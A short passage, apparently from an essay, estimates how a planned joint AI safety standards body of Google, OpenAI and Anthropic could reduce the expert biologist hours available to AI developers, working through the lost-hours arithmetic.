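A new standards body could affect the supply of experts more directly. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hope to launch one by early 2027. If it hired ten biologists who had each been giving developers five hours a week, developers would lose 50 hours a week. Over 42 weeks they would lose 2,100 hours, as much as sharing saved the three developers in the example above. To make up for this loss, the body would have to save developers that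 much duplicated work about every ten months.
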